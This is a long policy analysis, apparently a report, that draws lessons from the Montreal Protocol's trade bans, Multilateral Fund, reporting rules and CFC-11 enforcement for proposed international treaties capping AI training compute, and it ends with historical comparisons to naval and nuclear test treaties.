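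MIRI's draft treaty therefore goes beyond trade measures. It allows sanctions, then cyberattacks, and finally the seizure or destruction of hardware against any state that moves towards superintelligence. MIRI's researchers cite North Korea and Iran as examples of how governments have dealt with states that pursue dangerous technology. North Korea's example is discouraging, since it built nuclear weapons despite some of the harshest sanctions in the world. The sabotage of Iran's programme is closer to what MIRI has in mind, but doing the same to the United States or China would risk a war.

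The gain from building a superintelligence first, g, depends on what governments believe about the technology. If Washington and Beijing both thought that a superintelligence would escape its makers, g would be zero or negative, and neither would need much persuading to join. If either thought that it could keep control, no plausible trade ban would be enough to bring it in. Trade rules can do little to settle that disagreement about control, which is one reason why shared evidence like that from the ozone panels would matter so much.

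A rule on entry into force could at least keep the United States or China from being bound before the other ratified. If the United States again held 60 per cent of the world's AI chips and China 20 per cent, a treaty modelled on the Montreal Protocol could bind the United States without China, because it would take effect once countries with two-thirds of the chips had ratified. A threshold above 80 per cent would require both to ratify.

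Keeping the two countries within a tightening limit would be harder than getting them to sign. Each cut would increase the burden of membership and, if one country complied, would give the other more to gain from returning to large training runs, secretly or openly. A trade ban just strong enough to keep both countries within a modest limit would therefore fail at a later cut, unless they had come to fear the technology more by then.

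## Extra time and money for developing countries

The trade bans did little to persuade China and India to join. In 1987 the parties offered developing countries a later deadline, and in 1990 they offered money as well. Some AI proposals include a similar offer for countries that accept limits, usually access to computing power or AI models.

### The ten-year delay

Article 5 of the Protocol gave developing countries ten extra years to meet the limits on CFCs if they used less than 0.3 kilograms of the controlled chemicals per person a year. Their use could grow during that time if it stayed below that level. Under the current text (Ozone Secretariat, *Article 5*), the later cuts start from a country's average consumption in 1995 to 1997, or from 0.3 kilograms per person if that is lower.

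The parties applied the ten-year delay for developing countries to the London schedule, not to the faster Copenhagen dates. Article 5 countries therefore had to freeze their use of CFCs in 1999, halve it by 2005 and end it by 2010, fourteen years after developed countries. This was still stricter than the 1987 text, which would have required them only to halve their use by 2008.

The allowance of 0.3 kilograms per person would have let developing countries, with about four billion people, use 1.2 million tonnes a year, roughly what the whole world used in 1986. Many of their governments still thought it unfair. UNEP's *Report of the 2nd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1990) records a delegate's complaint that developing countries had to stay 70 per cent below the developed countries' level, and that the quota had forced officials to turn investors away. Malaysia called the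 treaty "a trade war by environmental decree", according to Duval's *The Future of the Montreal Protocol* (1999).

### How China and India bargained

The 1987 text mentioned financial help for developing countries but set up no way to pay it, and China and India stayed out. Both used few CFCs at the time, and in June 1990 the treaty's 60 parties accounted for more than 90 per cent of world production and consumption. China and India had leverage because their use could grow. At 0.3 kilograms each, their two billion people would have used 600,000 tonnes a year, and outside the treaty their use had no limit.

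China and India attended the London meeting as non-parties. Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister, offered at least $9 million towards a fund, rising to $15 million if other major consumers joined. The fund's total budget was likewise conditional, with $160 million for 1991 to 1993 and up to $80 million more if China and India joined. After the parties adopted the new text, India's delegate said that the original had discriminated against developing countries, that the amended version met many of their concerns, and that she would recommend it to her government. China's delegate also promised to recommend it. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

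The United States resisted a new fund until shortly before the meeting, partly because it feared that developing countries would ask for the same on climate change. When the parties created the fund in the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision II/8*, they stated that it did not prejudge arrangements for other environmental problems.

### What the Multilateral Fund pays for

The Multilateral Fund pays the "agreed incremental costs" of complying, meaning the extra cost of switching compared with carrying on as before. If a refrigerator factory spends $1 million on new machinery, $100,000 on retraining and $200,000 on a more expensive refrigerant during the changeover, and saves $150,000 on electricity, the Fund could pay the net cost of $1.15 million. It would not pay to make the factory bigger.

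The Ozone Secretariat's *Annex IV* lists other costs that qualify, including patents, imported substitutes and the early retirement of plants. For HFCs, the Fund also covers the profit a producer loses by closing a plant and compensation for its workers, according to UNEP's *Report of the Executive Committee of the Multilateral Fund* (2025). The Fund had bought out CFC producers in the same way, agreeing in 1999 to pay China $150 million and India $82 million to close their CFC plants in stages.

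Seven developed and seven developing countries sit on the committee that approves the spending. If they cannot reach consensus, they vote under the same double-majority rule as the parties, so neither the donors nor the recipients can decide alone.

Article 5 also provides that developing countries' capacity to meet the limits "will depend upon the effective implementation of the financial co-operation" and the transfer of technology. A country that cannot comply because the funding or technology has fallen short may notify the Secretariat. The other parties must then meet to consider its case before they can start non-compliance proceedings against it.

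India soon used this dependence to press donors to pay. By October 1994 donors had paid $216 million of the $393 million they had pledged since 1991, and the Fund had paid out only $25 million. India said it would leave the Protocol unless developed countries kept their promises. Donors eventually paid about 88 per cent of what they owed for 1991 to 1995, although the United States argued that it had no legal obligation to pay. Duval thinks that refusing to pay would breach the London Amendment.

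### What the money achieved

By May 2025 the Fund had received $5.06 billion and approved $4.28 billion for 10,198 projects. UNEP reports that these projects eliminated 498,605 tonnes of ozone-depleting substances, weighted by the damage they do, compared with 488,766 tonnes planned. That total overstates the effect because it adds 205,377 tonnes of production to 293,228 tonnes of consumption, and some of the same chemicals appear in both. The cost was about $8,600 a tonne using the combined total, or $14,600 counting only consumption.

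Independent assessments of the Fund were less favourable at first. Elizabeth DeSombre and Joanne Kauffman subtitled their 1996 study "Partial Success Story". Later results were better. China closed all but one of its remaining CFC plants in July 2007, two and a half years before its deadline, and India stopped making CFCs in 2008.

The Fund deserves only part of the credit, because substitutes had become cheaper and the market for CFCs was shrinking. South Korea and Taiwan gave up CFCs without its money, but both depended on exports far more than India did. The buyouts gave Indian and Chinese producers a reason to close plants that could still have sold CFCs at home.

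Donors and recipients still disagree about how much money is enough. In Kigali in November 2026, the parties agreed on $695 million for 2027 to 2029, of which $360 million is new money and $335 million is left over from earlier budgets, the Ozone Secretariat reports. The previous three-year budget was a record $965 million, according to the Multilateral Fund. The technology panel had estimated the need at between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion, allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026) reported during the talks. The agreed sum is little more than half of the lower figure.

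The shortfall may be smaller than it looks. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *48th Meeting of the Open-ended Working Group* (2026) reports that, at a preparatory meeting in July, Australia and the United States said the last round of funding had far exceeded what developing countries needed. The panel had also calculated the required cuts from each country's baseline instead of its actual use. A large sum was left unspent, which supports the donors' claim, though slow projects could also be the reason.

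### Growth during the delay

The delay gave producers a reason to expand in developing countries while factories elsewhere closed. Developing countries also had a reason to use more CFCs between 1995 and 1997, because they could then start their cuts from a higher level. In 1996 Chinese planners aimed for a 30 per cent increase in refrigerators that used CFCs, although the country's environment agency was drawing up a strategy to eliminate the chemicals.

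CFC output in developing countries covered by Article 5 more than doubled between 1986 and the mid-1990s, to a little over 100,000 tonnes a year. Over the same period, developed countries' output fell from around a million tonnes a year to less than a tenth of that. The growth offset less than a tenth of the reduction, and some of that growth would have happened without a treaty as more people bought refrigerators. After 1996, factories in Article 5 countries also could not legally sell CFCs to developed countries, because the treaty counts imports as consumption.

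The delay caused extra damage even though Article 5 countries never came close to using their full allowance. If they had used it all, the treaty would have failed. Cheaper substitutes and the Multilateral Fund's early projects probably did more to keep their use down than the ceiling of 0.3 kilograms per person, which most of these countries were well below.

### What AI proposals offer

MIRI's *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, in the version on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, relies mainly on excluding non-parties. Only parties may own or run AI chips that could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised. The treaty's agency would collect compulsory contributions on a scale derived from the UN's, as the Multilateral Fund does. But these would pay for the agency's regular work, and help with beneficial uses of safe AI would depend on voluntary contributions.

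This version gives smaller countries more power than the one that requires both the United States and China to consent. Elected members from different regions would hold ten of the fifteen seats on the Executive Council, and a majority could change the thresholds if the members failed to reach consensus within 24 hours.

Cullen O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* (2024) puts more weight on sharing. It proposes that states regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits widely (especially with countries that would otherwise miss out), and use export controls on chips to stop outsiders from undercutting them. The name refers to Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that offered civilian nuclear technology to other countries. The Windfall Clause, which O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020, would have AI companies promise in advance to give away part of any extraordinarily large profits.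 Countries would not have to accept any limit to benefit.

Atoms for Peace also shows the risk of sharing technology that has military uses. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The Montreal Protocol avoided this risk because a factory that makes CFC-free refrigerators can't be used to damage the ozone layer. A country could use donated AI chips for prohibited training, and a country that received a copy of a model could keep training it. Remote access to monitored data centres, which MIRI would allow even to outsiders, is safer.

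Remote access is a weaker incentive, however, because most countries can already buy access to leading AI models. A treaty would have to offer something that companies do not, such as cheaper computing power or a guarantee that no government will cut off the supply for political reasons. Countries that have watched the United States restrict China's access to chips may value the guarantee more than the discount.

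### A grace period for computing power

If every country may train models up to the same ceiling, a country that is behind can catch up without breaking any rule. This is harmless only if models at the ceiling are safe. If, for illustration, each developer at the ceiling had a 1 per cent chance a year of causing a disaster, the yearly risk would be about 2 per cent with two developers, nearly 10 per cent with ten and 26 per cent with thirty. A large cut in one country's CFC emissions can outweigh growth in another's, but one developer's caution does not undo a disaster caused by another.

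A delay would be worse if the ceiling dropped each year to offset better algorithms. A country that followed the same schedule several years later could then use far more computing power than the countries that started first. The table shows the ratio for each of the three rates of improvement discussed earlier.

| Delay | 1.5-fold a year | Threefold a year | Sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.5 | 3 | 6 |
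| 2 years | 2.3 | 9 | 36 |
| 5 years | 7.6 | 243 | 7,776 |
| 10 years | 58 | 59,000 | 60 million |

Even a two-year delay in accepting the ceiling could let a latecomer overtake the leading countries if it had enough chips, and companies from those countries would want to build their data centres there. Latecomers could safely have extra time to register their chips and train inspectors, but they would need to accept the ceiling on the same day as everyone else.

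An allowance per person would not solve the problem either. A tonne of CFCs does the same damage whether one factory or a thousand shops release it, but chips can work together on a single model. If a treaty allowed one H100 for every 10,000 people, a country of 1.4 billion could own 140,000 of them. Running at full speed, those chips could complete a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP, the ceiling Miotti and Aguirre propose, in under three months. A country of 14 million could own 1,400 chips and would need more than 20 years.

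### Who would need compensation

The Multilateral Fund was cheap because the countries that needed help were giving up little. The largest contributor, the United States, initially pledged $13.3 million a year. A limit on AI computing power would cause the largest losses for the leading companies and for governments that want the military and economic advantages of being ahead.

Buying those companies out would cost far more. The Fund's entire income since 1991 is about an eighth of one per cent of the $4 trillion that Scher cited as the value of Nvidia's shares. Share prices reflect the profits that investors expect, so they roughly indicate the cost of full compensation, although a modest limit would remove only part of those profits. It is also unclear who would pay. No international fund paid DuPont to stop making CFCs. Poor countries would benefit from a safer world, but their taxpayers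 will not compensate American technology companies. The American and Chinese governments could decide whether to compensate their own firms.

Money would do even less to ease rivalry between governments. Neither Washington nor Beijing would accept payment for letting the other get ahead. If both hold back, neither loses its relative position, so each most needs good evidence that the other is complying.

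A fund could still help countries that are neither poor nor leaders in AI, such as those that host large data centres for foreign companies. It could pay their inspectors and compensate them for lost investment, much as the Multilateral Fund pays for customs training. But an AI treaty should not include the Protocol's clause that ties compliance to payment. If donors paid late, as they did in the early 1990s, some countries would have a legal excuse to exceed the ceiling, and a single training run above it might do irreversible harm.

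A treaty on computing power would also need to revise its list of recipients regularly. In 2025 China was still an Article 5 country and held one of the developing countries' seats on the Fund's committee, although it was one of the two leading countries in AI. The treaty could base concessions on how many chips a country has and end those concessions automatically once the country passes a set number.

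## Detecting and handling violations

Trade bans and payments influence a government only if others notice when it breaks the rules. The Montreal Protocol has no inspectors and relies on figures that each government reports. Chemists have still caught one large violation by measuring the air, because CFCs from any country spread around the planet. Measuring the air would not reveal violations of a limit on AI training.

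### What governments report

By 30 September each year, every party must report to the Ozone Secretariat how much of each chemical it made, imported, exported, destroyed and used as feedstock in the previous year. If a country makes 10,000 tonnes of CFC-11, destroys 500 and uses 3,000 as feedstock for other chemicals, the treaty counts its production as 6,500 tonnes. If it also imports 1,000 tonnes and exports 2,500, its consumption is 5,000 tonnes. A government that overlooks a hidden factory, or believes a company that wrongly labels its output as feedstock, can report that its country met the limit when it didn't.

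According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025), 194 of the 198 parties had sent their 2024 figures by the end of October 2025. The Secretariat can spot inconsistent figures, but it cannot send inspectors into factories. The Multilateral Fund has auditors check the plants it pays to close, because governments accept audits as a condition of the money.

A 1997 amendment added licences for imports and exports, partly in response to smuggling. Developed countries had stopped making CFCs for their own use in 1996, but factories elsewhere still made them cheaply, and millions of American cars still needed CFC-12. Officials in Miami ranked CFCs close behind cocaine among smuggled goods by value. Some smugglers labelled new CFCs as recycled, because the treaty did not limit recycled ones. Under the licensing system, the exporting and importing countries each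 keep a record of a shipment, and customs officers can investigate when the records don't match.

In November 2026 the parties discussed improving licensing, reporting and measures against illegal trade, but the Ozone Secretariat reports that they could not agree even on tools for voluntary use. At a preparatory meeting, many developing countries had opposed new reporting duties, and India had objected that naming countries in breach could look punitive, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026).

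### Help before punishment

The parties adopted a procedure for violations in Copenhagen in 1992. A case can begin when one party raises doubts about another's compliance, when the Secretariat notices a problem in a party's figures, or when a government reports that it cannot comply despite its best efforts. A committee of ten parties looks for a settlement and makes recommendations to the full meeting of the parties. The meeting can offer money and technical help, issue a caution, or suspend a country's rights under the treaty, including its right to trade in the chemicals.

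Russia was the hardest early case. In 1995 it told the other parties it would miss the January 1996 deadline and asked for several more years. Its economy had collapsed, and its factories could not afford to convert. The committee treated the request as an admission of future non-compliance. That December, the parties refused to move the deadline but recommended international funding for Russia's phaseout, provided it reported its progress. They also restricted its exports of the chemicals, over Russia's objections.

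Russia could not draw on the Multilateral Fund because it was not an Article 5 country. Its funding came from the Global Environment Facility and from a group of governments that agreed in 1998 to pay to close its last CFC factories. Russia closed them in December 2000, almost five years late. The arrangement suited a government that admitted its problem and wanted the money. Russian output had also fallen steeply with the economy before most of the funding arrived, so the procedure deserves only part of the credit.

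The parties first suspended a country's rights in November 2025, 33 years after they adopted the procedure. North Korea had repeatedly made and used more HCFCs than it had promised, so the parties suspended all trade in HCFCs with it until it complies. The country was already under heavy sanctions, and the decision had little effect on the others. At the same meeting, they only asked Tajikistan for a plan of action and Zambia for an explanation after both exceeded their limits on HFCs. They also failed to confirm the members of the committee that handles such cases, and had to hold an extraordinary meeting the following July to do so.

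### The CFC-11 that nobody reported

By 2010 every country was supposed to have stopped making CFC-11 for uses that release it. Governments had reported almost no production since 2006. Old insulating foam was still leaking the gas, but the leaks should have shrunk each year.

*An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (Montzka, Dutton and colleagues, 2018) showed that CFC-11 emissions had risen. Between 2002 and 2012 the concentration of CFC-11 had fallen by about 2.1 parts per trillion a year, which the one-box model used earlier for CFC-12 explains. Natural breakdown removed a little over 4 parts per trillion a year, and emissions of 54,000 tonnes, at about 24,000 tonnes per part per trillion, put back a little over 2. By 2015 to 2017 the yearly fall had slowed to about 1 part per trillion, and Montzka and colleagues calculated that annual emissions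 had risen by 13,000 tonnes, give or take 5,000.

A change in the winds that carry CFC-11 up to the stratosphere, where it breaks down, could also have slowed the decline. In computer simulations, the winds explained at most half of the apparent increase in emissions. Two other measurements pointed to new emissions. The difference in CFC-11 concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had grown by half, as expected if someone in the north was releasing more. After 2012, CFC-11 at the Mauna Loa observatory in Hawaii also began to rise and fall with industrial gases that come largely from eastern Asia. Demolished buildings could not plausibly have released enough CFC-11 from old foam to account for the increase. Montzka and colleagues concluded that someone was making CFC-11 without reporting it.

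The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, says in *New atmospheric study pinpoints large-scale CFC-11 emissions in eastern China* that its 2018 investigation found widespread illegal use of CFC-11 by Chinese foam makers.

Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, traced much of the global increase using stations at Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan. Air arriving from China carried more CFC-11 than clean ocean air, and they used a model of the winds to work out where the excess was emitted. Nature Asia reports that emissions from eastern mainland China were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014 to 2017 than in 2008 to 2012, mostly from around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. That was at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global increase, and nobody has located the source of the rest.

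China inspected its foam and chemical industries in late 2018 and 2019 and closed some illegal plants, though inspectors found far less CFC-11 than the air measurements implied. Global CFC-11 emissions fell by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, to 52,000 tonnes, close to their level before the increase. The unusual pattern at Mauna Loa also disappeared. Park, Prinn and Rigby (2021), in *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals from eastern China*, found that production there had declined during 2017 and 2018. They estimated that new foam in the region could still hold up to 112,000 tonnes of CFC-11 that will leak over the coming decades, but they thought the world had avoided a substantial delay in the ozone layer's recovery.

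It took about five years for anyone to publish evidence of the violation, and roughly another year for emissions to return to normal. The parties did not need to punish China, because the offenders were companies breaking Chinese law and the government had reasons to stop them. A government responsible for the violation would have been much harder to deal with.

### Places the stations cannot see

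Global measurements can show that emissions have risen, but locating the source requires nearby stations. The Conversation (2019) pointed out that the CFC-11 case had exposed gaps in the station networks. If the illegal factories had been in central Africa or South America, scientists would probably have known that somebody was cheating, but not who.

This has since happened with HCFC-141b, another chemical used to make foam. *A renewed rise in global HCFC-141b emissions between 2017–2021* reports that global emissions grew while governments reported lower production. Station measurements were enough to estimate emissions from only four regions: northwestern Europe, east Asia, the United States and Australia. These regions produced about 30 per cent of the world's emissions, and their total seemed to have fallen slightly, so the increase must have come from elsewhere.

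Experts advising the parties have identified ten possible sites for new stations, in southern and south-east Asia, southern Africa, the Middle East and central South America. In July 2026 Saudi Arabia and India stressed that hosting a station was voluntary and that stations would not be used for policing. Iran asked whether neighbouring countries within a station's range would also have to consent. In November the parties again failed to agree, this time on the arrangements for host countries. Governments were content to rely on open-air measurements from other countries' stations, but some are wary of new stations that could detect emissions from their own factories.

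### Known emissions with no clear violation

HFC-23, a very strong greenhouse gas, is a by-product of making HCFC-22. China and India, which made 75 per cent of the world's HCFC-22 in 2017, began programmes in 2015 to cut HFC-23 emissions. Stanley, Say and colleagues (2020) calculated in *Increase in global emissions of HFC-23 despite near-total expected reductions* that these programmes should have cut global emissions by 87 per cent between 2014 and 2017, but emissions rose.

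The expert panels still cannot account for 9,600 to 13,300 tonnes of the gas emitted each year. The parties do not dispute that the gas is in the air, but they have not agreed on who should explain it. In November 2025 one delegation wanted the panels to examine the discrepancy in eastern China, but others objected to naming a region and the parties removed the reference. The parties' November 2026 decision encourages countries to voluntarily share emission estimates based on air measurements.

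Feedstock emissions are a problem with the rules themselves. Reimann and colleagues estimate that about 3.6 per cent of feedstock typically escapes, roughly seven times what governments assumed when they exempted it. About 2.5 per cent leaks during production, 0.5 per cent during distribution, and 0.6 per cent when factories turn it into something else. Feedstock use also grew by 163 per cent between 2000 and 2024, partly to make HFOs, the refrigerants that replaced HFCs. The resulting emissions would delay ozone recovery over the middle latitudes from about 2066 to 2073.

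Susan Solomon, who worked on the study and on the original research into the ozone hole, told MIT that feedstock chemicals are "a bug in the system". A company that leaks 3.6 per cent of its feedstock does not break any treaty limit. When delegates discussed improving the data in November 2025, some objected to the extra work, and one questioned why they should collect data on chemicals the treaty exempts. The talks ended without agreement.

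A compute treaty could easily have a similar flaw. If it exempted training for safety research or medicine, companies would have a reason to classify more of their work as exempt, and inspectors would need to know what that work involved as well as how much computing it used.

### How inspectors could check a training limit

A treaty agency could begin with a register of AI chips. Since a few factories make nearly all of them, the agency could record each chip as it left the factory and update the record whenever somebody resold it, much as countries use licences to track shipments of CFCs. Chips sold before the treaty would be harder to trace. The agency would have to work out their locations from sales records, customs data and owners' declarations, and smuggled chips would be missing from most of these.

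The register would show where chips were but not what they were doing. The owner of a declared data centre could report each training run, and inspectors could compare the report with the chips' electricity use and the traffic between them. A large pretraining run keeps thousands of chips busy together for weeks, whereas demand from a chatbot's customers rises and falls during the day. Inspectors could also repeat a random stretch of the training from the developer's saved records and check that they got the same result.

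The electricity and traffic measurements are less useful for detecting reinforcement learning. Much of that training consists of a model producing answers for a program to grade, which looks a lot like serving customers. A developer could therefore disguise some prohibited training as ordinary business unless inspectors could see the software.

Finding undeclared data centres is closer to arms control than to enforcing the Montreal Protocol. Governments could use satellite images, electricity records, informers and spies, and demand an inspection of any suspicious site. The Chemical Weapons Convention has allowed such "challenge inspections" since 1997, but its members went more than 25 years without requesting one. Accusing another government carries diplomatic risks, and a failed search would embarrass the accuser.

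MIRI's draft treaty combines all of these methods. It requires owners to move every cluster of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s into declared facilities that the treaty's technical body monitors. If that body cannot tell whether the chips are doing prohibited work, the owner must switch them off until it can. The draft also protects whistleblowers, lets governments pass on intelligence, and provides for challenge inspections. An undeclared cluster above the 16-H100 threshold would itself be a violation, so inspectors would not have to prove that anyone had used it for training.

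The table shows why the line is so low. It gives the time a hidden cluster would need to reach MIRI's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP if every chip ran at peak speed. Real runs would take perhaps two or three times as long. The last column uses Scher's comparison of one H100's power use with an average home's.

| Hidden H100 chips | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Electricity use, in homes |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 years | 16 |
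| 100 | 4 months | 100 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 10,000 |

A cluster of 1,000 chips would fit in a warehouse, use no more electricity than many factories, and arrive in a lorry or two. By contrast, the people who broke the CFC-11 ban had to make thousands of tonnes of the chemical every year to have a noticeable effect.

### What exists in December 2026

Intelligence gathering is the most developed of these methods, since governments already have satellites and spies, and large data centres are hard to hide. American export licences give officials some information about where advanced chips go. The European Commission depends on companies to count their own computing operations under the EU's notification rule, much as the Ozone Secretariat depends on governments to report their own data.

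No international agency keeps a register of AI chips or has the right to enter a data centre. Researchers are still working on chips that could prove what they had computed, and on reliable ways to check training without exposing a company's secrets. A treaty signed now would have to rely mainly on declarations and intelligence for its first few years.

### Training leaves nothing in the air

CFC-11 stays in the atmosphere for about half a century, and winds spread it around the world. A scientist in Hawaii can therefore detect emissions from an illegal factory in China without the Chinese government's permission, and other laboratories can repeat the measurement. Training a model leaves no similar trace, because the heat dissipates into the surroundings and the resulting file can stay on the developer's own disks.

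Outsiders can test what a released model can do, but they cannot infer from its abilities how much computing power was used to train it, since better algorithms would produce the same abilities with less. According to Anthropic, outsiders misjudged even its public models, and they would know far less about one that a government kept secret.

A government that distrusted its rivals' declarations of computing power could not check them with its own instruments, whereas American and Soviet scientists could take their own ozone readings. It would have to rely on spies, whose findings it could not easily publish, or on inspectors the rival had agreed to admit. This is a serious weakness for a treaty between the United States and China, so a credible limit would need agreement on access to data centres from the start.

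### What a missed violation costs

The ozone treaty could work even with slow enforcement. Russia made CFCs for almost five years after its deadline, and the unreported CFC-11 will add less than 2.5 per cent to the chlorine in the air if the factories stay closed. Each extra tonne does a little more damage, so a system that catches 90 per cent of illegal production prevents about 90 per cent of the harm.

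One successful training run could do most of the harm. If inspectors had a 90 per cent chance of catching each prohibited run, a government that tried five times would have a 41 per cent chance of completing at least one. The risk of being caught might deter it from trying, but only if the penalty were severe and quick. A cluster of 100,000 H100s could finish a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in under two weeks at peak speed. A committee that met twice a year and responded to violations by first offering help would learn of the run long after somebody had copied the model.

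The Protocol's patient approach would still suit honest mistakes, such as a developer miscounting its operations or a poor country registering its chips late. Governments are more likely to report such problems themselves if they expect help. But a state that deliberately built a secret cluster would not lack money or advice, so Russia's case offers little guidance on how to stop it.

CFCs became easier to police as the limit approached zero, because there was less legal production to conceal illegal production, but a limit on training compute gets harder to police each time governments lower it. Under a ceiling of 10²⁷ FLOP, a developer who wanted to exceed it tenfold would need 100,000 H100s running at peak speed for more than three years, and satellites would probably find the site. Exceeding a ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP tenfold would take 1,000 chips and about four months. Governments would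 therefore need inspectors in place well before the ceiling became low enough to stop dangerous models.

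## Whether partial limits lead to a full stop or take its place

Governments give up less under a high ceiling on computing power than under a low one, so they might admit inspectors more readily. Partly for this reason, some people who want a full stop to frontier AI development would accept a modest limit now and try to lower it later. Others who want a full stop expect that a modest limit would become permanent, and that governments would cite it when refusing stricter ones.

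### The stepping-stone argument

The case for starting small has four premises, each depending on the ones before it.

1. A weak limit is easier to agree on than a strong one.
2. Once in force, it creates an agency, records of who is doing what, and companies that would gain from further limits.
3. These lower the cost of the next step.
4. The steps come before the harm is irreversible.

In 1987, governments could not agree to phase out CFCs, but they did agree to cut them by half. Expert panels and the makers of substitutes then showed that a phaseout was affordable, and the phaseout came early enough for the ozone layer to recover.

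Suppose, for illustration, that each of the last three premises has a 70 per cent chance of holding if the earlier ones do. A weak limit would then lead to a full stop in time about one time in three. That makes the weak limit worth backing if the chance of a full stop without it is 5 per cent, but not if that chance is 50 per cent. The weak limit may also gain some time even if nobody ever tightens it.

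### How a weak limit could get in the way

Critics of starting small think a weak limit could make a full stop less likely. Public alarm pushes politicians to act, and a signed treaty lets them tell worried voters that the problem is under control. A legal ceiling also suggests that models below it are safe, although nobody knows at what scale they become dangerous.

Companies would adapt to the ceiling too. A developer that had already trained a model above it would own a product that rivals could not legally match by using as much computing power. That developer would oppose raising the ceiling, and would also oppose lowering it so far that it could no longer update the model.

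A ceiling on single training runs would also let chips pile up. Suppose it stayed at the size of today's largest run for five years while the world's stock of AI chips doubled and algorithmic efficiency tripled every year. When the ceiling lapsed, developers would have 32 times as many chips, and their algorithms would be 243 times as efficient, so effective compute could jump almost 7,800-fold. Without the ceiling, the same growth would have come in steps, with some time to study each generation of models. The stock of chips would probably grow more slowly than this, because companies that could not use more chips for training would buy fewer, but even a much smaller jump would be dangerous.

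In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) applied the argument to a draft federal bill that Anthropic had circulated to lawmakers and that Politico published in October. Hashim thought passing the bill could close off stronger regulation when Congress seemed open to it. The bill would also arguably make it harder to block a dangerous model. Campaign groups had raised a similar worry in a September letter published by the advocacy group ARI (2026), asking senators not to trade strong state laws for weaker federal standards.

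Anthropic's draft has not had that effect so far, since members of Congress put forward two stronger proposals within seven weeks. But Hashim's worry was about Congress passing a weak law, which it has not done.

### Treaties that governments found easy

One test is whether other weak treaties grew stronger. *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) warns that this kind of evidence can mislead. Other scholars had noticed that governments usually keep their treaty promises even when nobody punishes violations, and had concluded that punishment matters little.

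Downs and colleagues compared these scholars to a school board member who finds that orchestras with fewer rehearsals make no more mistakes at school concerts than others, and decides that rehearsals are a waste of money. She has not noticed that those orchestras may be playing easier pieces. Governments likewise tend to choose treaties they expect to be able to keep.

Downs and colleagues measure a treaty's depth by how far governments depart from what they would have done without it. In their model, two countries with tariffs of 100 per cent agree to cut them, and each can punish the other for cheating by raising tariffs again. As the cuts get deeper, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty. Two periods of punishment are enough to sustain a cut of 5 per cent, but even permanent punishment cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 per cent. A treaty can therefore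 tighten for a while under its original enforcement and then stop before reaching deeper cuts.

They count the Montreal Protocol as shallow because, like Sunstein, they think governments were willing to make the cuts anyway. They add that most of the cuts came before ratification, which does not fit the steep fall in developed countries' output over the following decade. The claim about willingness is harder to dismiss. If CFCs were cheap to give up, that may be why governments deepened the treaty, and it would then be a poor guide to limits on something as valuable as AI.

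However, the 1987 treaty may have made the phaseout cheap, since research on substitutes more than doubled after governments signed it. By 1990 a phaseout looked shallow partly because the earlier agreement had changed what governments wanted. Downs and colleagues accept that changes in technology and prices have done more for cooperation than enforcement has. They doubt that policymakers know how to bring about such changes, but the ozone treaty probably brought them about.

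In a 1998 article, *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism*, the same three scholars argued that a few governments that want deep cooperation should start an organisation and admit less willing ones later, because if everyone joins at the beginning, the least willing members keep the limits weak. *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?* examines whether a related problem arises in world trade talks, where members decide by consensus and a growing membership may make further cooperation harder.

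That advice is hard to follow for AI because the governments most willing to act are not the ones whose companies lead the field. Aguirre (2026) notes in *Statement* that 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared in September 2026 that AI must stay under human control, and that President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern it a day later. Aguirre wants every country to shut its market to AI companies that cannot meet basic safety requirements. If enough rich countries did this together, they could put pressure on American and Chinese companies, though this would work better for limiting sales than for limiting training.

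### Battleships

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 resembles a limit on AI computing power because it was meant to stop great powers from racing to build expensive machines. The United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy stopped building battleships for ten years, with a few exceptions, and scrapped many of their existing ones. They also capped each country's total tonnage, with Japan allowed three-fifths as much as the United States or Britain. The treaty called for a conference eight years after it took effect to consider changes in technology.

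The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 did not limit the number of smaller warships called cruisers, so the navies competed to build those instead. The powers failed to agree on cruisers in Geneva in 1927. In London in 1930, the United States, Britain and Japan limited cruisers, destroyers and submarines as well. For a few years, the Washington treaty seemed to have been a successful step toward broader limits. But Japanese naval officers resented their smaller share, Japan gave notice in 1934, and the limits on it ended after 1936. Within a year it had begun building the *Yamato*, the heaviest battleship ever built.

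Downs and colleagues cite this treaty as both the most ambitious arms control agreement and the one with the worst compliance record. The Japanese cruiser *Atago* was 20 per cent heavier than Japan had announced, and American officials failed to detect most of Japan's violations. Two American aircraft carriers exceeded the 33,000-ton limit by about 3,000 tons, which the United States justified by citing a clause on protection against air and submarine attack. Downs and colleagues also list the *Yamato* among the violations, unfairly, since Japan built the ship after its treaty obligations had ended.

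### Nuclear tests

The 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty banned nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union left out underground tests because they could not agree on inspections. The Americans wanted at least seven inspections a year on Soviet territory, and the Soviets offered three. In the preamble, the parties said they would keep working towards an end to all tests.

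Much of the public anger about nuclear testing had been over radioactive fallout, which was turning up in children's milk. Testing underground removed most of the fallout, and the protests faded. American military leaders supported the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty on condition that a vigorous programme of underground testing continued. About two-thirds of all American nuclear tests took place after the treaty.

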